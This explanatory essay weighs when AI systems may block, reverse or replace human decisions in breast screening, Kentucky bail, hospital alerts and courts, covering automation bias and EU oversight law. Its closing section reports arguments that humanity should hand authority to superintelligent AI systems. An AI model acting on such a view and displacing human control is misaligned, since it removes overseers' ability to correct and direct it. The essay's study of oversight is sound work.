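# When AI systems should be allowed to override human decisions in high-stakes judgement

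## What it means for a machine to overrule a person

An automated system overrides a person when it blocks, reverses or replaces a decision that the person has made or would have made. Some hospitals and sports already allow this, and researchers in medicine and law disagree about how much further it should go. For example, a radiologist might mark a woman's breast X-rays as normal when an AI system has rated the same images as highly suspicious. Somebody or something then has to decide whether she goes home or comes back for more tests.

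In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women screened at 12 sites in the German breast screening programme between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists could choose whether to use AI software, and those who used it read the images first. If they marked an examination as unsuspicious and the software had rated it highly suspicious, an alert outlined the suspicious region, and they had to review their decision and accept or reject the suggestion. The software could therefore make a radiologist look again, but it could not call a woman back for tests. The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women turned out to have breast cancer. They kept their original reading in the other 1,156.

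### Degrees of authority

A system can have several degrees of authority between playing no part in a decision and making it alone, and the weakest is advice. Judges in Kentucky decide whether an arrested person must post bail to go free until trial, usually within minutes and over the phone. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how, before June 2011, a court officer could tell the judge that an algorithm had scored the defendant as low, moderate or high risk, and the judge decided how much weight to give the score.

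A default that a person must give a reason to change is a little stronger. From June 2011, Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for every defendant with a low or moderate risk score. A judge who decided otherwise had to give a reason, although saying "flight risk" to the officer was enough. Hospitals use this kind of default too. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a blood-pressure alert for kidney patients that opens with an order already selected. A doctor who overrides it must choose a reason from a list.

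The next type is the forced second look, in which the system cannot change the decision but can require someone to reconsider it. The German alert sent the case back to the same radiologist. The case can also go to another person, as in *AllotNet* (2026), a model for allocating humanitarian aid. Under its rule, the system may line up applications for human review, but "it may not reject anyone on its own."

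A hard stop is a computer block that stops an order unless a set condition is met. Rader, Philip and colleagues (2026) describe one at a Massachusetts hospital that wanted fewer needless tests for *C. difficile*, a bowel infection. If a doctor ordered the test for a patient who had been in hospital for more than two days and had recently taken laxatives, which also cause diarrhoea, the computer blocked the order until an infection specialist approved it.

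In reversal after the fact, a person decides first and a machine then undoes the decision. Professional tennis adopted this arrangement in 2006, when some tournaments first let players challenge officials' in-or-out calls using the Hawk-Eye camera system. If the cameras contradicted a call, it was overturned in front of the whole stadium. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) places this kind of review between recommendation and full automation.

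In the most extreme case, the machine decides alone. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the 56.7% of examinations that the software tagged as normal and the tag had been the final result. Makers of autonomous diagnostic agents aim for something similar. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) argues that no such agent should operate unless a patient or clinician can demand human review before its output takes effect. Under that rule, the agent would decide alone only when nobody requested a review.

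Hard stops, reversals and sole decisions count as machine override, but advice, defaults and forced second looks do not, because the decision changes only if a person changes it. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since a default that took an hour of paperwork to escape would work much like a block. A hard stop may also be narrower than its name suggests. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), a classification of powers over automated systems, notes that a veto prevents an action along one path but does not guarantee that other paths are closed. The Massachusetts block ran only from 7 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, so it did not stop the same order at 8 p.m.

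These degrees also do not measure how much a system affects what people decide. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) separates formal authority from effective influence, and warns that human approval becomes ceremonial when the approver cannot inspect the evidence or has no real power to refuse. Kentucky's default had little formal force, yet Albright estimates that the recommendation by itself raised the rate of release without money bail by 30 to 40% in cases near the cut-off.

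### The other meaning of "override"

Much of the research uses "override" for the opposite of a machine overruling a person. In human override, a person departs from what the system recommends. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of computer alerts for doctors. They found that one of the most common measures was the "override rate", which counts alerts that clinicians dismissed or did not act on. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites an earlier review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that the median Kentucky judge overruled the recommended default about two-thirds of the time.

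*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) lists twenty arrangements that help distinguish machine override from human override. In ten of them a human decides and an AI contributes, and in the other ten the roles are reversed. In either set, the contributor may hold a veto. When a computer can stop a doctor's order, that is machine override, and the reverse is human override. One procedure may contain both, as in the Massachusetts hospital, where the computer blocked the first doctor and a specialist could lift the block.

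### Two errors

Whoever makes the final decision will sometimes act on a problem that does not exist (a false positive) or miss one that does (a false negative). In breast screening, recalling a healthy woman for tests is a false positive, and sending home a woman with cancer is a false negative. In a bail hearing, detaining a defendant who would have done no harm is a false positive, and releasing one who then commits a crime is a false negative.

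A change that reduces one kind of error often increases the other. When German radiologists accepted the alert, 541 women were eventually recalled. Of these, 204 had cancer. The other 337 did not, but they went through the worry of a recall and in some cases perhaps a biopsy.

The clinic at least finds out about those 337, because further tests show that the women are healthy. Courts seldom learn of the equivalent mistake. In *Who decides?*, Camner McKay (2025) describes a man whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which he could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can know whether he would have stayed out of trouble and come to court if the judge had released him, a difficulty that researchers call selective labels. Camner McKay suggests that judges may lean towards harshness because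 only their lenient mistakes, such as releasing someone who then offends, come to light.

### Trusting the machine too much, and knowing what it does not

When a person has the final say, how well that protects anyone depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, but it calls the idea that busy clinicians can reliably catch the errors a "fragile assumption". *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* links the bias to time pressure. Because the bias can arise even where a person keeps formal authority, as *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes, a signature on a decision is poor evidence that anyone examined it.

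If the system's answer comes first, the person has to tell good advice from bad after already seeing it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats this as a weakness of the usual set-up and proposes that human and machine judge each case separately. The German alert came close to separate judgement, since it appeared only after a radiologist had called the images unsuspicious, but the "normal" tags were visible in the worklist from the start. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The difference could be due to automation bias, or the tagged images could have been easier.

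People also err by trusting AI systems too little. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, an interview study, warns that clinicians may dismiss a system too quickly because they are confident in their own judgement, and that this can be just as dangerous.

Sometimes, though, a person has a good reason to depart from the machine, because they have information that the system lacks. *A mixed-methods study assessing the performance of a clinical decision support tool* reports on an alert at Yale New Haven Hospital that appeared when clinicians ordered a *C. difficile* test for a patient on laxatives. Clinicians bypassed it 74.5% of the time, and the most common reason, given in 48% of cases, was that the patient was passing more stools. Someone at the bedside can see that before any computer has a record of it. Other reasons depended less clearly on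 information the system lacked. Clinicians cited current antibiotics in 34% of cases, and a hospital's software could look those up. In 28% they cited an instruction from a senior doctor, who may or may not have known something more.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives errors in the data and unusual facts of a case as grounds for letting judges depart from an algorithm. So a disagreement does not by itself show that the human was mistaken. Almog and colleagues make this point by contrasting bail with tennis, where a line judge knows almost nothing relevant that the cameras miss.

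The amount of private information also affects whether advice helps at all. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who has some information, receives a signal from an AI, and treats the two as more independent than they are, so the person counts the shared evidence twice. When the overlap is large, this double counting means that advice is never the best arrangement, and either the human or the AI should decide alone.

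### Predictions and values

Many disagreements between a machine and a person are partly or entirely about values, though the examples so far have seemed to be about facts, such as whether a patient has cancer or a ball landed in. A prediction that a defendant will reoffend may later be proved right or wrong. But no outcome can settle how much risk of reoffending is acceptable to avoid jailing people before trial, because that is a value judgement.

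The two are easy to confuse because a recommendation contains both. Albright calls it a "normative mapping from predictions to actions". In Kentucky, the state's algorithm gave each defendant a score from 0 to 24, and the law recommended release without money bail for every score below 14. That covered 90% of cases, whereas judges had been granting such release in only 32%. To match what judges were already doing, the state would have had to set the cutoff at 4. For a defendant whose only points are the seven for facing a new charge while an earlier case is pending, the default is release. With a cutoff of 4, the law would have recommended nothing for the same defendant, and the judge would have chosen freely. A judge who refuses the default here may agree with the legislature about the risk but disagree about how much of it to accept.

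Values enter even earlier, when somebody decides what to predict. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes the choice of outcome, and of how to measure accuracy, as normative. Kentucky's score counted both a new arrest and a missed court date as misconduct. A judge who worries mainly about violence could object to that grouping even if she accepted all the figures.

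Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the gut. The doctor suspects the gut and suggests an outpatient appointment, while the system reports a high probability of a cardiac event and advises immediate admission. If they disagree about that probability, more tests may settle the question, and there is some reason to defer to the better predictor. But they could agree on the probability and still disagree about whether it justifies admission. That depends on the decision threshold, the probability above which it is right to act. The threshold depends on how bad a missed cardiac event or an unnecessary hospital stay would be for this patient, who may have a view on both. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, therefore argue that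 one has to identify the type of disagreement before deciding whether to defer to the system, overrule it or ask a second doctor.

There are three main views about when a machine should overrule a person. The first gives a person the final decision, and medical bodies such as the American College of Physicians lean towards this view, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). The second lets the more accurate decision stand. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* names the investor Vinod Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel among those who argue that AI alone could outperform doctors who use it. The third gives machines a limited power to overrule people under set conditions. These views differ on five questions: whether people catch a machine's mistakes, who is right when a person and a machine disagree,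 which error is worse, how people behave once a machine can overrule them, and whether anyone can undo a wrong decision.

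## The case for leaving the last word with a person

People can accept that AI is accurate and still want a person to have the final say. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, both doctors, defended this view in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. They accept that AI already matches or beats doctors at some tasks, such as making a diagnosis from a written case. But they argue, according to UVA Research News (*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026), that a diagnosis does not settle what to do next, because treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should run. They think a doctor has to make that choice with the patient and then answer for it, however accurate the software becomes.

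The judges of England and Wales took a similar position in the same month. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says the courts will adopt AI to "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* reports that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. This view forbids machine override, but not advice or even a forced second look.

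Supporters tend to run four arguments together. They are worth separating, because each depends on different facts.

### Reasons

When a court rules against someone, due process requires the judge to explain why. Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, bases his case against machine judges on that duty. In the paper presented in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), he argues that giving reasons keeps courts honest and is also part of what makes their orders binding. He says the losing side must have a justification to contest, one that addresses the particular case and that a human judge wrote and can defend. De Oliveira thinks a statistical system cannot supply this, however accurate it is over thousands of cases, because it produces only correlations.

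A high bail score in Kentucky means that defendants with similar records have often missed court or been arrested again. If a judge tells a defendant that he is a bad risk because he missed a hearing last year, he can reply that he was in hospital, but he can't answer a total of 17 points unless somebody tells him where the points came from.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the European Union's highest court, the CJEU, concerns a woman, called OQ, who was refused a loan. SCHUFA, the German company that had scored her credit, told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores. It withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and said that lenders made the actual decisions. The German court that first heard the dispute noted that the lender could not have explained the score either, because it did not have the information.

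OQ plainly deserved a better explanation, but it is less clear that she needed a human decision-maker. A law could have forced SCHUFA to disclose its weights, which would have given her something to contest. Current language models can also write a justification that addresses the facts of one case. That justification may not give the real grounds for the output, but the same is true of the reasons that judges write. Some human decision-makers explain very little anyway, like the Kentucky judges who only had to say "flight risk". De Oliveira can still insist that a human must stand behind the reasons, but his argument then depends less on the explanation than on having somebody who is answerable for it.

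### Responsibility

Parsons and Rodman think the lasting part of a doctor's job is being answerable, which they describe as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty". The profession held a similar principle before AI. Under the World Medical Association's International Code of Medical Ethics, doctors must take responsibility for their individual decisions and must not change a sound judgement because of instructions "contrary to medical considerations". A computer block that a hospital installed purely to save money would seem to be such an instruction, but the Massachusetts block on needless *C. difficile* tests would not, because it had a medical purpose.

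Judges use much the same language. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, has stressed judges' personal responsibility for "all material produced in their name" (UK Human Rights Blog, *The latest judicial guidance on AI*, 2025). His 2026 position statement repeats the principle for AI outputs, with a rule that the judge "remains fully accountable" (Rose, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, 2026).

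Part of the argument is that a patient injured by a mistake needs someone to explain what went wrong and, if necessary, pay compensation. Software cannot do either in a way that would satisfy the patient. If the software decided alone, the hospital could still pay, and its medical director could explain why it installed the system, but there would be nobody who had weighed up that patient's case.

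Parsons and Rodman also believe that clinicians who will have to answer for a result weigh the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". They add that a doctor who expects to see the patient again will think about which choices would preserve the relationship if things went badly. This is plausible, but having a stake in the outcome can also make a decision worse. Camner McKay suggested that bail judges may detain too readily because only their lenient mistakes are visible. Similarly, a doctor who fears a malpractice suit may order a scan that the patient does not need.

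The argument does establish that authority and responsibility belong together. If a hospital's software blocks a doctor's order and the patient dies as a result, it would be unfair to blame the doctor. The hospital could avoid this by giving the doctor the last word, or by keeping the block and accepting the blame itself. Parsons and Rodman would reject the second solution because they think nobody truly owns a decision without having reasoned about it. A reader who cares mainly about compensation and deterrence might accept that solution.

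### Individual circumstances

Parsons and Rodman argue that the technically correct answer is often wrong for the individual patient. Clinical trials study some kinds of people more than others. Patients may have several illnesses, a difficult situation at home, or aims that no trial measured. A drug that prolongs life on average could be a poor choice for a woman who mostly wants to stay alert enough to talk to her family.

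Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, makes the equivalent claim about courts. In a June 2026 article for *The Daily Telegraph*, reported in Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he argued that a judge must be able to empathise with people and "their aspirations, their failings and their follies", and that impressions and moral and emotional responses matter alongside logic. He wants judges to check AI-generated material for moral sensitivity as well as accuracy.

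A model can miss a fact, such as the worsening diarrhoea that Yale's clinicians reported, or what the patient wants. Both gaps can be filled, since a nurse can enter the fact, the patient can state the wish, and current AI systems can ask. Circumstances that nobody thought to ask about are harder to deal with. A person who is present may notice them, but a person in a hurry may not. For example, a Kentucky judge with a few minutes on the phone will not learn much about a defendant's failings.

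*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), an essay from the University of Tübingen's institute for medical ethics, uses this argument to conclude that limiting doctors' discretion would be legitimate, and perhaps obligatory, if a technology served patients better. Many of the argument's supporters would resist that conclusion. The essay starts from the same premise, that doctors must sometimes depart from general guidelines because these cannot fit every patient. But if that is why doctors have discretion, they are entitled to it only while it serves patients better than the alternatives do. Although patients may refuse treatment for a bad reason or for none at all, doctors have no comparable right to be arbitrary.

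The essay concluded that doctors still needed to decide for themselves, given the limitations of AI tools at the time. It also argued that a doctor's decision is free only if the doctor has enough information about the system, has enough skill to combine its output with everything else, and works somewhere that tolerates justified departures from that output. Where a hospital does not meet those conditions, its doctors have less freedom than their formal authority suggests.

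All this makes the case for a human final say depend on evidence, and AI tools have improved a great deal since the essay came out in March 2024. Parsons and Rodman want their conclusion to hold however accurate the AI is. The argument from individual circumstances cannot support that, which may be why they put more weight on responsibility.

### Legitimacy

A retired statistician who could predict reoffending better than any judge in her county still could not send anyone to jail. The power to detain people belongs to an office, with rules about who may hold it and how a defendant can challenge its use, and nobody gains that office by being good at prediction. In medicine, the authority to treat a competent adult comes mainly from the patient's consent, which accuracy cannot replace.

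Sumption calls judging "an inherently human business". De Oliveira holds that courts are legitimate because the losing side can contest their reasons. The English judges' position statement requires any use of AI to protect judicial independence and maintain public confidence.

However, the statistician lacks authority because nobody gave her any, and a legislature could give some to an algorithm. Kentucky's legislature went part of the way when it attached a default to a risk score. Legislatures also bind judges in cases that no legislator has seen, for instance by fixing minimum sentences. Anyone who accepts such laws has to explain why a binding algorithm would be worse. Probably the best answer is that citizens can read a statute and vote out the people who passed it, whereas the rule inside a large AI model is not written down in a form voters can read. That answer has some force against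 large models, but much less against a simple points score like Kentucky's.

Sumption also predicts that people will accept an unwelcome decision less readily if it seems to come from a machine. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested a related idea in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). In two experiments, ordinary people rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than proceedings before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing, and when its decision was easier to interpret. The researchers thought such changes might eliminate the gap.

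People seem to dislike machine judges partly because they expect them not to listen or explain themselves, but human courts can have those faults too. This is only indirect evidence about Sumption's prediction, because he was writing about people who lose their own cases, not people who rate imaginary ones. Surveys also can't settle whether a machine is entitled to judge, since people might come to accept a court that had no right to rule on their case.

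### Human oversight in European law

The European Union has put much of this view into law. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring, credit scoring, education and the administration of justice, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the current text, available as the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do so must be able to:

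- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular case not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this second check for police, border and asylum work if it would be disproportionate.

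Apart from that special case, Article 14 gives people the power to intervene but doesn't require them to approve each decision. As worded, it would allow a high-risk system to block a doctor's order as long as an overseer could lift the block. The English judges' position statement, which Rose quotes, is stricter and requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work.

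Article 14 is also fairly weak on automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the provider only has to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, a duty that is hard to enforce. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can warn of the bias in the manual but cannot control how many cases a hospital gives each radiologist.

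These duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending EU regulation that came into force on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and justice, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that technical standards showing companies how to comply were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still developing the others for high-risk systems.

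Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed when they are necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented, or when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

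The word "solely" in Article 22 seemed to let companies avoid the rule by having a machine do the work and a person issue the result. SCHUFA similarly argued that lenders made the decisions. The EU court held instead that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score and a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the court's observation that a consumer with too low a score is refused a bank loan "in almost all cases". The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes, so it protects people who never invoke it.

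This leaves some uncertainty about what counts as drawing strongly on a score. A bank that refused nearly everyone below a cut-off would fall under the ruling, but one that approved a third of them after properly reviewing their applications would be a harder case. The European Commission had also proposed amending Article 22, but a draft compromise among the member governments appeared to drop those amendments, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights group.

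### When the reviewer only signs

Many procedures keep a person in charge on paper while the machine in effect decides. The SCHUFA ruling therefore raises an awkward question for supporters of the human final say, which is whether any of the four arguments applies when an official signs the machine's decision without looking at the case.

When a person signs off on a machine's decision without reviewing it, the argument from reasons doesn't apply, because the signer has no reasons to give beyond the machine's. The argument from individual circumstances doesn't apply either, since nobody considered them. The argument from responsibility applies only in part. The signature identifies someone to blame, which may be its main attraction for some institutions. But Parsons and Rodman say that ownership is "real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision", and someone who signs without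 reviewing a decision has a stake in it but hasn't reasoned about it.

The hardest question is whether a decision is legitimate when a person approves it without reading it. A judge who signs an unread order still holds the office, and the order may well bind the parties until another court sets it aside. Someone who thinks legitimacy comes from the office alone could reluctantly accept this. De Oliveira could not, because he thinks legitimacy depends on reasoning authored by a human.

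EU officials also seem wary of reviewers who merely sign off on a system's output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) discusses draft Commission guidelines under which a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a reviewer who cannot overturn its output. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, thinks any such standard would be hard to enforce. A regulator can check that a company appointed and trained a reviewer, but it is much harder to check whether that reviewer could overturn a bad decision in practice. Even reviewers who look at each case miss some of the machine's errors.

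Proper review also takes time, which reduces the benefit of using the machine. The English courts have run pilots in which AI summarises documents and builds chronologies, partly to find out how much human checking the tools need. To check a chronology thoroughly, a judge has to read the underlying documents, which could take nearly as long as writing one. A judge who skips this step may never learn that the software left out an important letter. The omission could then change the outcome even though the judge wrote every word of the ruling. So even with modest tools, it is difficult to enforce the distinction between supporting a decision and replacing it.

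### Appealing to a person afterwards

Another option is to let the machine decide and have a person decide the case afresh if someone objects. The GDPR already allows this for some contracts and for people who have consented. This meets most of the four arguments better than a routine signature does, because whoever hears the appeal can consider the individual circumstances, give reasons and answer for the result. An official may well do more good by properly reconsidering 50 disputed cases than by signing 5,000 without reviewing them.

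However, only people who appeal would benefit. Some will not know that a machine decided their case, and others will be too ill or discouraged to object, so no person will have considered their cases. The official hearing the appeal also needs to know the grounds for the original decision. OQ's lender, for example, could have listened to her at length and with sympathy and still been unable to explain her score.

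Supporters of the human final say would probably disagree about this arrangement. Parsons and Rodman want someone to accept the risk at the time of acting, and a reviewer who arrives after the operation cannot do that. De Oliveira's test is whether a human author's reasoning remains "the operative legal act". A binding machine judgment would fail this test even if the loser could appeal, but a machine's draft might pass if it had no effect until a judge adopted it and gave reasons. Those who care mainly about having something to contest, and someone to contest it with, could accept an appeal in many ordinary cases.

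How much a right of appeal protects people depends largely on what happens to them while they wait. A lender can usually reopen a loan application a week later without doing the applicant much harm. The man in Fayette County spent 83 days in jail on bail that a judge had set. If a machine had set it, a successful appeal on day 80 would have spared him three days. A right of appeal would help a defendant like him much more if a person had to hear the appeal within hours, or if the machine's order could not take effect until a person had reviewed it.

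## The case for letting the more accurate decision stand

Suppose a hospital's AI system misses fewer cancers than its radiologists do and raises no more false alarms. If the radiologists can veto its findings, and their vetoes are wrong more often than right, some patients will go home with cancers the system had found. Supporters of the second view think that having a doctor who can explain and answer for the decision does not justify the resulting deaths. In a bail court, a bad veto would keep people in jail because a judge rejected a correct prediction that they would cause no trouble.

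On this view, the final say should go to whichever has the better record on the kind of case in question, the person or the machine. Sometimes that will be the person. But in much of the evidence for this view, which is far older than modern AI, people were less accurate.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of forecasting what people will do. A clinician studies the case and forms a judgement, while a statistical rule relies on how often similar cases had each outcome. Meehl limited the comparison to questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will break parole, and required that both sides have the same information. According to *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), he concluded that under those conditions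 the statistical rule would never do worse than the clinician.

The earliest study Meehl found came from Illinois, where the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the parole board in the 1920s. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as whether a man had ever held a job, gave each prisoner a point for every factor in his favour, and added up the points. Only one of the 68 men with 16 or more points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men who had fewer than five. He also compared his score with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists:

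| Forecaster | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |

The margins are mostly small. However, Burgess's score, calculated by simple addition, at least matched the two psychiatrists even though it made a prediction for every man and they could answer "uncertain" when a case was difficult.

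Later researchers pooled many such studies. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues examined 136 comparisons. The mechanical method was better by at least five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were within about five points in 48%, and clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a similar pattern in 48 comparisons in 2006. Statistical methods were more accurate in 52%, the two were roughly even in 38%, and clinicians were more accurate in 10%.

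So statistical rules are seldom less accurate than clinicians, but they are often no more accurate either. These studies also compare clinicians with formulas, so they don't directly show what happens when a clinician sees the formula's answer and can reject it.

### Scoring by averages

Many psychologists of Meehl's time thought the comparison was misconceived. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so. He will either reoffend or not, for reasons in his own life. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered a similar complaint about medicine ten years later. He said that if every patient were unique, doctors could learn nothing from earlier patients either, yet they choose treatments based on what they have seen before.

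Recht thinks the formula's success follows almost automatically from the way Meehl scored forecasts. Among cases with identical data, the event happens in some share, *q*. A forecaster who uses only that data has to give all of these cases the same probability, *p*. If the penalty for each forecast is the squared gap between *p* and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), the average penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The best forecast is therefore the group's own rate, which a good statistical rule estimates from past cases. If the forecast has to be yes or no, predicting the more common outcome for everyone in the group minimizes errors.

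Imagine 100 defendants with the same record, 30 of whom would miss court. A rule that predicts they will all appear is wrong 30 times. A judge who knows nothing more about them but tries to pick out the 30 will, on average, pick nine correctly. The judge will be wrong about 21 people who would have appeared and 21 who would not, a total of 42 errors.

Recht calls this a rigged game because choosing to count errors across many cases more or less decides who wins. He objects that people care more about what happens to them than about the average, and that doctors and judges often consider benefits that the score omits. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because a defendant who doesn't know whether he will be one of the errors has good reason to want fewer of them. The second is more serious, because a system that predicts survival perfectly can still recommend the wrong drug for a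 patient who cares more about staying alert. The argument from accuracy therefore works only where both sides agree on what counts as a correct answer. Meehl accepted a similar limit, since he thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

### Inconsistent judges and doctors

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made another argument in *Noise* (2021), based on the difference between bias, which pushes judgements in one direction, and noise, which scatters them. In one study they describe, 208 American federal judges sentenced the defendants in the same 16 hypothetical cases. The judges unanimously chose prison in only three, and sentence lengths also varied widely. Doctors reading the same scan also disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier readings.

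Because human decisions are noisy, what happens to a defendant or a patient depends partly on who is on duty. A points score like Burgess's removes this variation, because identical records always get the same total. Not every AI system has this advantage, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. A consistent score can also be inaccurate, and one that overrates the risk of one group will do so every time.

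### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known reason for letting a person depart from the formula. In his example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. A clinician who knows this will rightly put the chance of his going close to zero, while the table still gives 90%.

Both sides accept that such cases exist, but defenders of formulas think people see them far too often. A broken leg is easy to verify and practically settles the question. Most reasons for making an exception are much weaker, such as a judge's feeling that a defendant looked sorry. Every case has some unusual detail, so a person looking for an exception can nearly always find one. Experience may not correct this habit, because judges never learn which of the people they jailed would have come to court.

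The typical Kentucky judge rejected the recommended default more often than not. Some judges may have wanted to accept less risk, but if every rejection had rested on decisive information that the score left out, exceptional cases would have outnumbered ordinary ones.

Meehl answered that when a clinician insists a case is different, somebody should record how often the clinician is right in such cases. If that record is still worse than the actuarial table's, he thought, the clinician should be ignored. He ends his book by predicting that "always the actuary will have the final word".

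### When departures help

Human reviewers can fix many of a system's errors and still make the results less accurate overall. Suppose a system decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers then change 100 of its answers, fixing 40 errors but making 60 correct answers wrong. The number of errors rises from 100 to 120, even though the reviewers caught 40% of the system's mistakes. If a hospital reported only that 40%, its reviewers would look useful even though they were doing harm.

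If people depart from the system *D* times and are right in a share *r* of those cases, the number of errors changes by *D*(1 − 2*r*). When both kinds of error are equally bad, departures help only if the person is right in more than half of them. That can change when one kind is worse. If the 40 fixes were cancers the system had missed and the 60 spoiled answers were needless recalls, most people would probably accept the 20 extra errors.

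These reviewers were not careless. They departed from 40% of the wrong answers but from only about 7% of the right ones, which made them six times as likely to intervene when the system had made a mistake. Their difficulty was that right answers outnumbered wrong ones by nine to one. If their skill stayed the same, their usefulness would depend on how good the system was:

| System's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Errors after review |
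|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 53 | 173 |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| 10 | 4 | 66 | 72 |

These reviewers would help only if the system got more than about 14% of cases wrong. A review step that helped with one version of a system could therefore do harm with a more accurate version. Real reviewers might intervene less as they learned to trust the system, which would reduce the harm, but they might then miss more of its remaining mistakes.

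The hospital doesn't have to ban every departure. Suppose that 20 of the 100 departures relied on a specific fact that the system lacked, and 15 of those were right. The other 80 relied on a general impression, and only 25 of those were right. If the hospital allowed only the first kind, errors would fall from 100 to 90, fewer than with the system alone or with unrestricted review. Researchers have studied whether real departures reduce errors in bail hearings and diagnostic trials.

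### The dispute over Amodei's remarks

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the *New York Times* that he favoured turning "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though society would need time to adapt. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, brought both remarks wide attention that November.

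According to Mills, some Anthropic employees believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI has proved better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control. Similarly, proponents argue that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less or not at all.

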